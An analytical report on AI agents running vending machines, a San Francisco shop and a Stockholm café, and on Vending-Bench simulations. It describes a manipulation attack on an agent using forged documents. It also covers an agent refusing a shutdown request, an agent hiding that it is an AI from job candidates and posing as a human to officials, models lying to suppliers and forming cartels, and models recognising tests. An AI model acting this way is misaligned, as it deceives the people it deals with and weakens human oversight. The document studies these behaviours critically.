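That distinction matters legally. Another employee told the agents that the Onion Futures Act of 1958 banned the deal, and Anthropic repeats this. The current text of the ban, *7 U.S.C. § 13-1* in the U.S. Code (2024), prohibits contracts for the future delivery of onions made "on or subject to the rules of any board of trade", which is roughly an organised exchange. Violations are misdemeanours with a fine of up to $5,000. It is doubtful whether the ban covers an agreement made on Slack between an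 engineer and a vending-machine agent, although other American rules on derivatives might apply.

Seymour cancelled the plan and apologised for overreaching. Anthropic doesn't report either agent looking up the law, before the proposal or after the objection. The agents accepted the engineer's idea and then the colleague's correction, much as Claudius had once agreed both to give discounts and to end them. The correction saved the shop from a bad bet, but a false legal claim might have stopped the plan just as well.

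The agents did no better in other unfamiliar situations. When an employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius wanted to message the unidentified thieves to demand payment. It then tried to hire the employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, and backed down only when someone pointed out that it had no authority to employ anyone. Employees also tried to buy gold bars from the shop for less than the market price. The required checks helped with ordinary orders, but people at Anthropic couldn't write a procedure for every strange request in advance.

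### Two versions in a newsroom

Anthropic took the shop to The Wall Street Journal because its own employees had mostly lost interest in testing it. The trial lasted three weeks, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*. The agent started with $1,000 and could make individual purchases of up to $80 on its own. (A PlayStation 5 costs several times that, so a person presumably let that order through.)

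Anthropic had the reporters test the set-ups from both phases. After the first version gave its stock away, they tried a second with a newer model and Seymour Cash as manager. According to the Journal, this version resisted for a while, but after a reporter produced forged company documents, the agents made everything free again.

Published figures for the loss differ. Slashdot's headline gives hundreds of dollars, while OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, gives more than $1,000. The OECD text is AI-generated and so warrants some caution, but its figure matches the Journal's.

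The second version's initial resistance may mean that the changes helped, but the comparison has the same weakness as the one in Anthropic's office, because the model and the scaffold changed together. The reporters had also had practice by then. The trial shows that adding a manager can give people a new way to manipulate the shop. Forged documents about who was in charge could undo Seymour's authority, and the manager's rules then no longer protected the shop.

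The Fortune journalists who tried Vendo in 2026 used a similar trick, but it failed. One sent a fake letter on hotel letterhead that named senior colleagues and told the agent to treat a request as officially approved. Vendo rejected it, along with requests for firearms and marijuana. It also refused when a staff member asked it to shut itself down and hand control to a person. Lichtenberg reports that Petersson, smiling, raised the possibility of a self-preservation instinct. A simpler explanation is that Vendo treated the request like the forged letter, as an instruction from someone without the authority to give it. One short trial can't settle which explanation is right, or show whether the refusals came from a better model or better instructions.

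### The office machine in 2026

The machine at Anthropic's headquarters was still running in spring 2026, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, and Andon Labs had others at OpenAI and xAI. In June, Petersson told Lichtenberg that he no longer thought people could run it much better, but he gave no sales or profit figures to support this. He may be right about an ordinary week of restocking drinks and taking special orders, the part of the job that improved most in 2025. To test the claim, Andon Labs could give a person the same fridge, customers and budget for a few months, then compare the accounts.

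## What happened when agents were given a lease, staff and a credit card?

Neither of the businesses Andon Labs opened to the public in April 2026 had made a profit, according to the latest reports. Andon Market, the San Francisco shop, had a little over $60,000 of its $100,000 budget left after about five months, as etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reported in mid-September. The Stockholm café had spent most of its smaller budget by May.

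Andon Labs wanted a harder test than an office fridge. The company wrote in its launch post, quoted in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*, that running vending machines had become "too easy" for the newest models. Running a street shop means paying rent, managing employees, and dealing with customers and suppliers who are mostly strangers with no stake in the experiment.

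### What Luna controls

The company signed a three-year lease in Cow Hollow, an expensive district, for $7,500 a month. It then gave an agent called Luna a corporate card, internet access and the $100,000, with instructions to open a shop and make a profit. Rent over the whole lease comes to $270,000, so the budget would cover about 13 months even if all of it went to rent.

Luna first ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Andon Labs has since changed the model. The agent handles the banking, email, bookkeeping, purchasing, prices and staff schedules, and has access to the security cameras. *The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026) also lists a phone line. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), other software compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts Andon Labs when Luna breaks a rule. The company's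 staff can then step in on Slack. Luna explained in Andon Market's post about running the business that it asks what it calls "the Board" when it lacks a tool or isn't sure about strategy.

Andon Labs, not Luna, is the legal employer of the shop's workers and guarantees their pay. If Luna cancels a shift, people at the company sort out the wages, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of American reporting. The launch post promised that, "for now", nobody's livelihood would depend on an AI's judgement alone.

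Fortune (2026) reports that Petersson nevertheless describes the company's AI-run businesses as having zero human "decision-makers". That is a fair description of how Luna orders candles, but a much less accurate one of how the shop handles employment.

### Interviews with the camera off

Luna found painters on Yelp, briefed them by phone, paid them and left a review. It also commissioned a mural, arranged rubbish collection and had a security system installed. It advertised for staff on LinkedIn, Indeed and Craigslist and held about 20 interviews on Google Meet, each lasting 5 to 15 minutes. It turned down computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience, and hired two full-time workers.

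Luna got through this long series of ordinary jobs well enough to open a shop, though with some slips. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in the same incident database that covered the newsroom machine, mentions an attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan because of a system error. SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) makes a more serious charge in its headline. With so few employees, though, a pay gap alone isn't enough to tell whether Luna treats women differently or paid for some difference in experience or duties.

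Luna kept its camera off in the interviews. Backlund told Observer that in some cases Luna chose not to tell candidates they were talking to an AI. Luna told an Andon Labs employee that opening with this fact "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants." When one applicant remarked that she couldn't see a face, Luna immediately replied that it was an AI and had no face.

Luna didn't deny being an AI when the subject came up, at least in that call, but it left candidates to ask. The objection rests mostly on Luna's own reasoning. If Luna expected good applicants to walk away if they knew it was an AI, then the information mattered to their decision, and withholding it kept them from making that decision.

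Andon Labs responds to worries about workers mainly by pointing out that they have a human employer, guaranteed pay and full legal rights. Candidates who weren't hired get none of these protections, and they gave up their time for an interview without knowing whether a person or an AI was judging them. Andon Labs could have told them in one line of the job advert, and it would then also have learned how many people apply to work for an AI.

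### Too many candles

SFist (2026) reported that Luna failed to schedule anyone for opening day. Luna then understaffed the busy weekend hours and changed the rota after a discussion with the team.

A New York Times reporter who visited in April found bare windows and no sign on the front of the shop. The stock included two boxes of an imitation Connect Four, four copies of a book about mushrooms, and candles in every size and smell, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). Nothing had a price tag and employees apparently didn't know the prices, so customers had to ask Luna by telephone at the checkout.

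Having customers phone for prices is a good way to show off an AI manager, but a customer will often put a candle back rather than call to find out what it costs. Luna could have printed price labels or asked an employee to write them.

Backlund told Observer that Luna had done well at setting prices, but in the clearest published example, Luna charged $48 for Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, which normally sells for $25. A customer who finds the book for $25 on a phone has little reason to buy it from Luna, and may well doubt the shop's other prices too. The office shop made the opposite mistake with its tungsten cubes, pricing them too low.

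But the price may have started as a purchasing problem. An employee said that the shop gets many of its products from Amazon, and a shop that buys at retail prices has to charge more than retail to earn anything. If Luna paid $25 for the book, matching the usual price would have left no profit at all. The better remedy would then be a wholesale account. (Luna also stocks ceramics and children's books from local makers and traders, where customers can't compare prices so easily.)

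### Takings of about $133 a day

The shop had lost around $13,000 by late April, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*. Luna calculated that it needed to make about $500 a day to cover its expenses. Separately that spring, it estimated monthly operating costs of roughly $14,300 and revenue of $6,000 to $8,000.

By mid-September, total revenue had reached only about $20,000. Over 150 days, that is an average of about $133 a day, less than the price of five of the shop's $28 mugs. The table uses 30-day months.

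| | Per month | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| Luna's break-even estimate | $15,000 | $500 |
| Luna's estimate of operating costs, spring | $14,300 | $477 |
| Rent | $7,500 | $250 |
| Luna's estimate of revenue, spring | $6,000–$8,000 | $200–$267 |
| Reported revenue, first five months | about $4,000 | about $133 |
| Reported cost of the AI model, first five months | about $4,000 | about $133 |

Revenue covered a little over half the rent and about a quarter of what Luna estimated the shop needed. It was about the same as what Andon Labs paid Anthropic to run Luna. The first customers may have come out of curiosity and not returned, which would explain why revenue fell short of the spring estimate. Luna may also have been too optimistic. It told KTVU that it could turn a profit within three months, but the founders thought this unlikely.

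Even $500 a day may be too low a target. It is close to the monthly operating costs divided by 30, so it is enough only if those costs already include the goods. If they don't, and half of each sale goes on buying the product, the shop would need about $950 a day.

The $40,000 fall in the budget probably also understates the loss. If the revenue went back into the budget, the shop spent about $60,000 in five months. Rent was $37,500, leaving $22,500. Two full-time workers would together work about 1,730 hours in that time, so the remainder would pay them $13 an hour, less than California's minimum wage, with nothing left for stock, the painters or the AI model. Andon Labs must be paying some of these costs separately, unless the staff worked less than full time.

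A new shop can easily lose money for five months under a human owner too, and nobody ran a comparable boutique as a control. Petersson responded to the early losses by saying that the company would keep switching to the best available model and that one of them might eventually make a profit. Backlund hopes to keep Luna going for the full three years. That would give later models a better chance, though they would also take over the earlier models' stock, prices and reputation.

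### Is it a marketing stunt?

In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing Andon Labs. SFist had earlier guessed that most of the income would come from AI-obsessed tourists who film the telephone and perhaps buy a mug. The shop's homepage lists coverage in The New York Times, USA Today and NBC News.

Luna responded to the charge in its post. It said that in a single week it had decided on its own to order tinned seafood and greeting cards, sell art on consignment, and change the staff schedule. The founders say they want to measure what AI can do and have no plans for a chain of shops. Backlund thinks too little of this measurement is being done.

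The shop can serve as both publicity and research. A company that tests AI agents gains from being known for it, and the shop still produces real orders and accounts. But the publicity brings in visitors whom an ordinary boutique with bare windows would never get, so the sales overstate how well Luna runs the shop. Even with those visitors, sales came to $133 a day.

### Late for 17 of 23 shifts

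Andon Labs announced on 14 August 2026 that Luna had fired an employee, which the company believes no AI manager had done before. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Under a rule Luna had written, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026).

According to TechFeed's Japanese summary of The Decoder's coverage, Luna wrote the handbook six days before hiring the employee, and formally recorded only 6 of the employee's 17 late arrivals. On one day when the employee was late and working alone, the shop opened 68 minutes late.

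The worker was on time only six times, so the third late arrival came on the ninth shift at the latest, and probably around the fourth. Some of the late arrivals may have had an excuse, but even the six that Luna recorded were twice the three in its rule.

Luna approved a trip to buy snacks on the company card and then withdrew its approval, but the employee bought them anyway. Another time, when nobody else was there to watch the shop, Luna told the employee to "STOP" and not leave. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to do "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit."

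| Stage | What Luna did | What people at Andon Labs did |
|---|---|---|
| Making the rule | Wrote the attendance policy | Served as the legal employer |
| During the late shifts | Recorded six late arrivals and took no contractual action | Left the matter to Luna for a time |
| Review | Found the policy, proposed a formal warning, then dismissal | Told Luna to look for the policy and reconsider the employee |
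| Dismissal | Recommended parting ways | Reviewed the recommendation and carried it out |

The reports differ on how Luna handled the lateness before the review. The Star describes Luna as routinely forgiving it, while Stan and Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* mention escalating warnings and extra training over several months. Luna may have done both, sending reminders that had no consequences.

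The difference matters because the policy put a formal warning before dismissal. Ynetnews reports that Luna first proposed a formal warning and only later recommended firing the worker. Dismissal was the next step if the earlier warnings had been formal, but if they were just Slack messages, Luna's first proposal followed its handbook more closely than the firing did. Petersson told Business Insider that the company would have stepped in against an illegal or unethical decision, and that this firing was warranted.

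### Whose decision was it?

Andon Labs says the handbook "disappeared" from Luna's memory, but Luna found the policy once someone told it to look, so the text must have survived in its records. The problem was that nothing led Luna to open the file when the employee came in late. A scaffold could automatically put the attendance rules in the prompt whenever someone reports a delay, much as the office shop's inventory tool always showed an item's cost.

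Such records matter more if Luna's model changed. Luna opened the shop on Sonnet 4.6. In reporting the firing, The Star names the newer Claude Opus 4.8, while Stan still names Sonnet 4.6. If The Star is right, the model that recommended the dismissal had not written the handbook and could know the policy only from what the scaffold had kept.

Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, though, because a closed shop is obviously a problem even without a handbook. In a separate case in July, an employee said they would be half an hour late and then opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna, which was running on another model, Claude Fable 5, had replied "no stress, get here safe," and it logged the incident as "no issue". Etailment counts 27 late arrivals that led to no warning. If that figure covers the whole shop, someone other than the dismissed worker was late at least ten of those times.

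This looks like the eagerness to please that Andon Labs found in the agents running its vending machines, but directed at employees instead of customers. Luna was also generous with requests for days off. Staff may well prefer such a manager, and the money at stake was small. The shop is open 56 hours a week, so it takes in about $17 an hour. Opening 68 minutes late would cost around $19 in sales. Seventeen such delays would cost about $320, which is under 1% of the fall in the budget, although unreliable opening hours can also discourage customers from coming back.

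The company asked Luna whether the employee was "really the right fit", which hinted at the answer it expected. Luna may have simply agreed, as Claudius had with whoever was arguing with it about discounts. Andon Labs replayed the case with seven leading models. The most advanced ones reached the same verdict while weaker ones hesitated more, which suggests the verdict wasn't a quirk of one model. The company could test how much the wording contributed by asking the same question about an employee who is always on time.

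Andon Labs described the firing as a single event and one "where we had to remind her to act." It also reported that Luna then moved too quickly to fill the vacancy, recommending a candidate who was possibly underqualified and had missed the first interview. Petersson thinks a human boss would have acted on the lateness much sooner. He is probably right, since a human manager would have had trouble overlooking 17 late arrivals.

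Observers had worried that Luna would police its workers too closely, and the OECD entry lists its surveillance of them among the project's harms. Luna could have used its cameras to enforce the rules minute by minute, but it formally recorded only about a third of one worker's late arrivals. If Andon Labs switched to a stricter model, that model would have the same cameras. Petersson has said that developers increasingly train models to be "more ruthless and follow goals". He also said that the more ruthless models earned more in the company's tests, which gives a shop run for profit a reason to choose the kind of manager its staff would like least.

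Leniency hasn't kept the staff entirely safe either. According to etailment's summary of a Der Spiegel report, Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law unless the workers watched out for it themselves. People at the company therefore did the part of the manager's job where mistakes could have harmed an employee.

### Eggs for a kitchen without a stove

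The Stockholm café, run by an agent called Mona, opened on 18 April 2026. In *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm*, lukaspetersson writes that the idea was to move the experiment to another continent and "add European bureaucracy". Mona sourced the coffee, set the menu prices and applied for food permits. It also wrote the job adverts, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and hired two baristas, whom it manages over Slack.

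In the first week Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the kitchen has no stove. When the baristas pointed this out, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes were spoiling too quickly, so Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas eventually set up a "Hall of Shame", a shelf where customers can see Mona's strangest purchases (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*).

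The tomato order is the more revealing mistake. Mona had noticed a real problem and found a product that solves it, since canned tomatoes keep for years, but it had not considered that they don't suit sandwiches. The baristas knew this, as anyone who has made a sandwich would, so requiring Mona to ask them before buying a new ingredient would probably have stopped both orders.

Other purchases may be less foolish than they sound. Mona also ordered 6,000 napkins, but napkins don't spoil, and a café that serves 50 people a day with two napkins each would use them up in two months. Backlund complains that attention to the failures hides how capable the agents are. He has a point, because sensible orders, such as milk, don't go on the shelf, and Andon Labs hasn't published the share of Mona's orders that were fine.

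The café took 10,000 kronor, about $1,068, in its first week. By early May its sales had passed $5,700, but less than $5,000 of its budget remained, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). The budget had been more than $21,000, and much of it went on setting up, UNB's *AI agent runs experimental Stockholm café as experts raise concerns* reports. If Daily Sabah's figure dates from about 5 May, the café averaged more than $300 a day, over twice what the San Francisco shop averaged over five months. This is weak evidence about which agent was the better manager, because a café can count on regular customers more than a shop stocked with candles can, and the café was getting its first press attention.

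### Strangers who never agreed to take part

Mona's dealings with the authorities caused more serious trouble than its groceries. When it applied for an alcohol licence, it posed as an Andon Labs employee because, according to Observer, it believed officials would prioritise a human. For an outdoor seating permit, it sent the Swedish police a made-up sketch of a street it had never seen.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a popular AI blog, enjoyed the anecdotes but objected to experiments that take up the time of people who aren't part of them. Random Chaos' *AI-run Stockholm cafe wastes supplier and police time, raising experiment ethics* summarises his complaint. The baristas knew they were working for an AI and customers could walk past, but suppliers had to deal with Mona's mistakes and police officers with a drawing that didn't match the place it showed. AI Village has faced the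 same objection over unwanted emails from its agents.

The founders wanted to run the first such businesses themselves, under close monitoring. That is a reason to do the experiment, but it doesn't excuse letting a false sketch reach the police, which closer monitoring should have prevented.

One café run this way hardly matters to the Swedish police, but the bad applications would be a problem if there were a thousand. Officials get bad applications from people all the time, but a person spends an hour filling in a form badly, which limits how many anyone sends. An agent can produce an application in a minute or two at almost no cost, so most of the effort falls on whoever has to read it.

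Andon Labs could have a person read every message to a public office before it goes out, as Anthropic had a person approve its office shop's purchases. The company would still learn most of what it hopes to about the agent, because it would have a record of what Mona meant to send. It would miss only the officials' replies, and the checking would take its own staff's time instead of other people's.

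## What do repeated simulations add to single live runs?

Repeated simulations show how much an agent's results vary when the task stays the same. A live shop runs only once, so readers can't tell skill from luck by looking at its accounts. In the first version of Vending-Bench, from February 2025, the best model made money in three of its five runs and failed in the other two. Researchers can also change one thing at a time in a simulation, whereas Anthropic gave its office shop a new model and new tools together.

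### A shop made of software

Backlund and Petersson gave each agent $500 and a vending machine with twelve slots, and charged the agent a fee of $2 a day. A run lasted 2,000 messages, or fewer if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was the agent's final net worth, counting its cash, the money in the machine and its unsold stock at wholesale prices.

The agent's prompt held 30,000 tokens of recent history. The agent also had a scratchpad, a store of labelled entries and a database it could search by meaning, none of which had a size limit.

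To buy stock, the agent searched the web for real wholesalers and wrote them emails, which stayed inside the simulation. GPT-4o replied overnight in the wholesaler's name, using search results about the company's real products. The goods arrived a few days later, and a second agent did the simulated physical jobs, such as filling the machine and collecting the cash.

A formula determined how much the simulated customers bought. GPT-4o gave each product a reference price, a normal level of daily sales and a price elasticity, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. For example, if a drink sells ten cans a day at a reference price of $2.00 and has an elasticity of 1.5, raising the price by 25% to $2.50 cuts sales by 37.5% to 6.25 cans. If each can costs $1.00, daily profit drops from $10.00 to about $9.40. The program then adjusted sales for the weekday, the month, the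 weather and the variety on offer, and added random noise.

Most runs took five to ten hours of real time, so the researchers could repeat several months of trading five times for each model and also vary the conditions. When they removed the daily fee for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, it sold no more than before and often just waited for the next day.

### An average that hides two outcomes

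Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average, $2,217.93, though its worst run finished with $476.00. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $906.86, and each of the other seven models averaged less than $600. One person with no prior knowledge of the task tried it for five hours and finished with $844.05.

Sonnet's results varied too widely for its average to describe a typical run. Two of the five runs ended at or below the starting $500, and together they contributed at most $976 to a total of about $11,090. The other three therefore averaged at least $3,370. A single trial could have made Sonnet look four times as good as the human or unable to make a profit.

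The comparison with the human is much weaker than the one between models because the human made only one attempt, which doesn't show how much a person's results would vary. The human did think they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however many times they tried. Sonnet noticed that sales rose at weekends, which the human missed.

### From a delivery date to the FBI

Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. The agent ordered goods and got an email with an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, it assumed the goods had arrived and told the second agent to put them in the machine. The second agent returned errors because the goods weren't in storage yet. Deliveries could come later in the day, so the agent only had to wait or check again.

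The agent treated the errors as a system failure. It also misread the rules, concluding that the business would end after ten days without sales rather than ten days of unpaid fees. It searched for emergency contacts, wrote to an executive team that didn't exist, and then announced that the business had closed.

The simulation kept charging a $2 daily fee. The agent believed the business no longer existed, so it treated the fee as theft and addressed a report of "ongoing cyber financial crime" to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. When the scaffold prompted it to continue, it refused because "the business is dead", and later cited the laws of physics as a further reason. It listed $24 as stolen, equal to twelve daily fees, and $476 as still at risk. The $476 exactly matches Sonnet's lowest score, so this was very probably its worst run.

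Each step followed fairly sensibly from the one before. If a business really had closed, it would be reasonable to complain about an unexplained daily charge. But the agent never went back to check its first assumption, and with each email it sent, the false account took up more of its prompt.

The same misreading started breakdowns in other models. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, too early, and accused the supplier of keeping its money. It set legal deadlines that shrank from thirty days to one second. In o3-mini's worst run, the model wrote about calling a tool instead of making the call in the required format, and continued for about 1,300 messages. Gemini 2.0 Flash, from Google, also gave up, but hundreds of messages later it reread the date on a delivery email, realised the goods had come and resumed selling.

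Any one of these incidents could have happened in a live shop. Only the repeated runs show that different models made the same mistake, and that a clearer delivery notice would probably have prevented many of the failures.

### Were the agents running out of memory?

Backlund and Petersson concluded that memory limits didn't cause the breakdowns, largely because the day sales stopped correlated only weakly with the day the context window filled up. The table gives the underlying averages.

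| Model | Sales stopped (day) | Window full (day) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 |

The low correlation, 0.167, depends on one model. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, the correlation for the other eight is about 0.81, so the result is too sensitive to one model to show whether full windows cause breakdowns. There is no good reason to leave that model out, and even the higher figure wouldn't prove causation, because an agent that is already breaking down may send many messages a day and fill its window early.

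The paper has better evidence against the narrower claim that the models failed simply because long prompts confuse them. The models could accept 100,000 to 2 million tokens, far more than the 30,000 they received. The prompt also stopped growing once the window was full, yet Sonnet kept selling for weeks after that.

Losing old information is a different problem, which begins once the context window is full and each new message pushes out an old one. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after that point, three of them within a week, as one would expect if forgetting played some part.

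The researchers also tested GPT-4o mini with context windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. Agents with larger windows did worse, and those with smaller windows didn't use their notes noticeably more. This counts against the idea that a bigger window would have fixed the problem, at least for one small model with five runs per setting. It is weak evidence on whether good notes help, because the agents may not have used theirs well at any window size. Even Sonnet wrote a long summary each day and never read any of them back, though writing them may have helped it think.

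The delivery failures are the most direct evidence that forgetting didn't cause every failure, because those agents remembered the date and drew the wrong conclusion from it.

### A year with worse suppliers

Andon Labs used what it learned from its live machines to build a harder successor, *Vending-Bench 2*. The agent again starts with $500 and pays $2 a day, but it runs for a full simulated year and is scored only on its final bank balance. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or switch the goods after a deal. Honest suppliers still bargain hard, deliveries run late, trusted firms go out of business and customers demand refunds. The agent also has better tools for notes and reminders.

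A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an unofficial summary, puts the context limit at 69,000 tokens, after which the software trims the history. So for most of the year, the agent still has to work without seeing most of what it has done.

The leading score has nearly tripled since late 2025.

| Model | Released | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
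| Gemini 3 Pro | Late 2025 | about $5,500 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | $8,018 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring 2026 | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $15,515 |

The Gemini figure comes from Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. Andon Labs reports that the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year, whereas the models of early 2025 used them less as the year went on. It also reports that the best models find good prices by haggling or changing suppliers.

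Some of the differences in the table are small enough that they could easily be luck. Opus 5 beat Opus 4.7 by $245, and Andon Labs lists its score with a spread of ±$2,094. If that is the standard deviation of five runs, the uncertainty of the average is $2,094 divided by the square root of five, or about $936, nearly four times the lead. Astra's lead of $4,333 over Opus 5 is much harder to explain by luck.

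Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the year, about four times Astra's balance, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Nobody appears to have tested this estimate with a person, and in the first Vending-Bench the only human participant earned less than the best model.

Scores also don't include the cost of running the model. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a simulated year cost $810 with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Astra's average score was $1,087 higher than GPT-6 Sol's $14,428, but subtracting those costs reduces its lead to $381.

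A published benchmark can also lose some of its value once models have read about it. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report from November, Claude Fable 5.2 realised it was in a test and recalled from the Vending-Bench paper that each product has an elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy and customers' complaints were part of the test. It was partly right, since Andon Labs had included such problems deliberately, but this didn't help it much. The model placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices, haggled weakly and came twelfth.

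### Where the $11,182 came from

Vending-Bench Arena puts several agents at the same location, each with its own machine. They can email one another, trade and send money, but each gets its own score. Customers can buy from a cheaper rival, so price wars are common.

Andon Labs' leaderboard lists $11,181.87 as the average of Claude Opus 5's solo runs, but in summer 2026 several outlets mistakenly reported that the model had made $11,182 in this competition. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* attributes the figure to a year of "competitive vending machine operation", and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) presents it as the highest balance in a contest with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. TechFeed reports that GPT-5.6 Sol won the July contest with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3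 with about $3,200.

Because of the mix-up, TechRepublic writes that Opus 5 reached its record while breaking agreements with rival agents. The record came from a solo run, which has no rivals, so broken agreements and price cartels can't have contributed to the $11,182. False claims to suppliers could have, because both tests include suppliers.

Competition usually lowers scores. GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530 over four arena games in September, 27% less than it earned alone. Claude Opus 5.5 earned only 12% less, $8,094 compared with $9,235 alone. So a real shop with competitors nearby may do worse than a solo score suggests.

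### Did dishonesty pay?

Several high-scoring models lied to suppliers, typically by inventing a lower offer from someone else. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This is sensible, because models often misremember prices. Some high-scoring models also agreed on prices with rivals or broke such agreements. Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its arena games.

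Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 earned much less than Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 still joined some price agreements, but the company found none of the deception or attempts to gain power over competitors that it had seen in other recent Claude models. These results seem at first to confirm that honesty reduces earnings.

Most of its failures had little to do with honesty, though. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It also accepted prices roughly twice as high as Opus 4.7's, often left the machine mostly empty, and wrote a dozen overlapping notes with names such as "endgame_plan" and "ENDGAME_PLAN".

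Memory may have contributed. Opus 4.8 did much better one level below its highest reasoning setting. At the highest setting, it wrote about five times as much reasoning, and the scaffold had to condense its history more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that the model could remember things for longer at the lower setting, which would support part of the explanation that the 2025 paper rejected. But when the company tried the lower setting with Claude Fable 5, the results hardly changed.

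Other models also make a simple trade-off between honesty and profit unlikely.

| Model | Average solo balance | Conduct reported by Andon Labs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected cartels |
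| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Gave suppliers accurate prices |

The model with the best result achieved it without lying. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Fable 5 deceived a supplier and was the only model to start price cartels in five arena games, yet it finished below both of its rivals. Petersson has said that the more ruthless models earned more in his company's tests. That may be true among some Claude models, but it does not describe the full list of models well.

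Deception could still increase profit within a single model's runs, since a supplier sometimes matched a false offer. Andon Labs could measure this by running the same model with and without a clear instruction to deal honestly. The current instructions state that the agent will be judged only on its bank balance.

The models also often recognized that the shop was simulated, so their behavior may not show how they would act in a real one. An agent may cheat only because the customers aren't real, or behave well only because it suspects a test. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Andon Labs noticed that Opus 4.8 seemed to refuse some schemes mainly because it expected a penalty built into the simulation.

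### A stock-control rule beats four agents

Rising Vending-Bench scores show that newer models do better than older ones, but not whether a much simpler program could do better still. In October, *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a larger business. One agent runs 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, starting with 40,000 Chinese yuan. The machines share one warehouse and are located in factories and other workplaces, campuses, offices, and residential and commercial areas.

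The agent chooses from 1,372 products, which reach the warehouse three days after it orders them. They sell only after someone puts them in a machine, and each visit costs 35 yuan per machine per day. Products expire after 30 or 90 days, and the fine for selling an expired one is 1,000 yuan. Unsold stock also adds to the warehouse rent. The final score counts cash plus unexpired stock, valued at cost.

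Shi and colleagues based simulated demand on six months of sales from 99 real machines. In a later period, total simulated sales volume was within 0.7% of the real total, but the simulation was much less accurate for weekly sales at single machines. They chose the customers' response to prices themselves and didn't test it against real data.

The competing program uses a stock-control method from the 1950s. It stocks enough of each item to meet demand with a probability of *u*/(*u* + *o*), where *u* is the profit lost on a missed sale and *o* is the cost of an extra unit. If a missed sale loses 4 yuan of profit and an extra unit costs 1 yuan in rent and waste, the probability is 4/5, or 80%. If weekly demand is normally distributed with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20, that takes about 117 units. With 60 in stock and 20 on the way, the program orders 37. It also keeps products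 that sell, tries out prices locally and refills the machines weekly. It uses only information available during the run.

| Operator | Final net assets, thousand yuan | Standard deviation, three runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309.35 | 34.09 |
| Rule-based program | 210.97 | – |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148.43 | 16.70 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133.92 | 27.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103.04 | 11.33 |
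| Kimi K3 | 91.52 | 41.75 |

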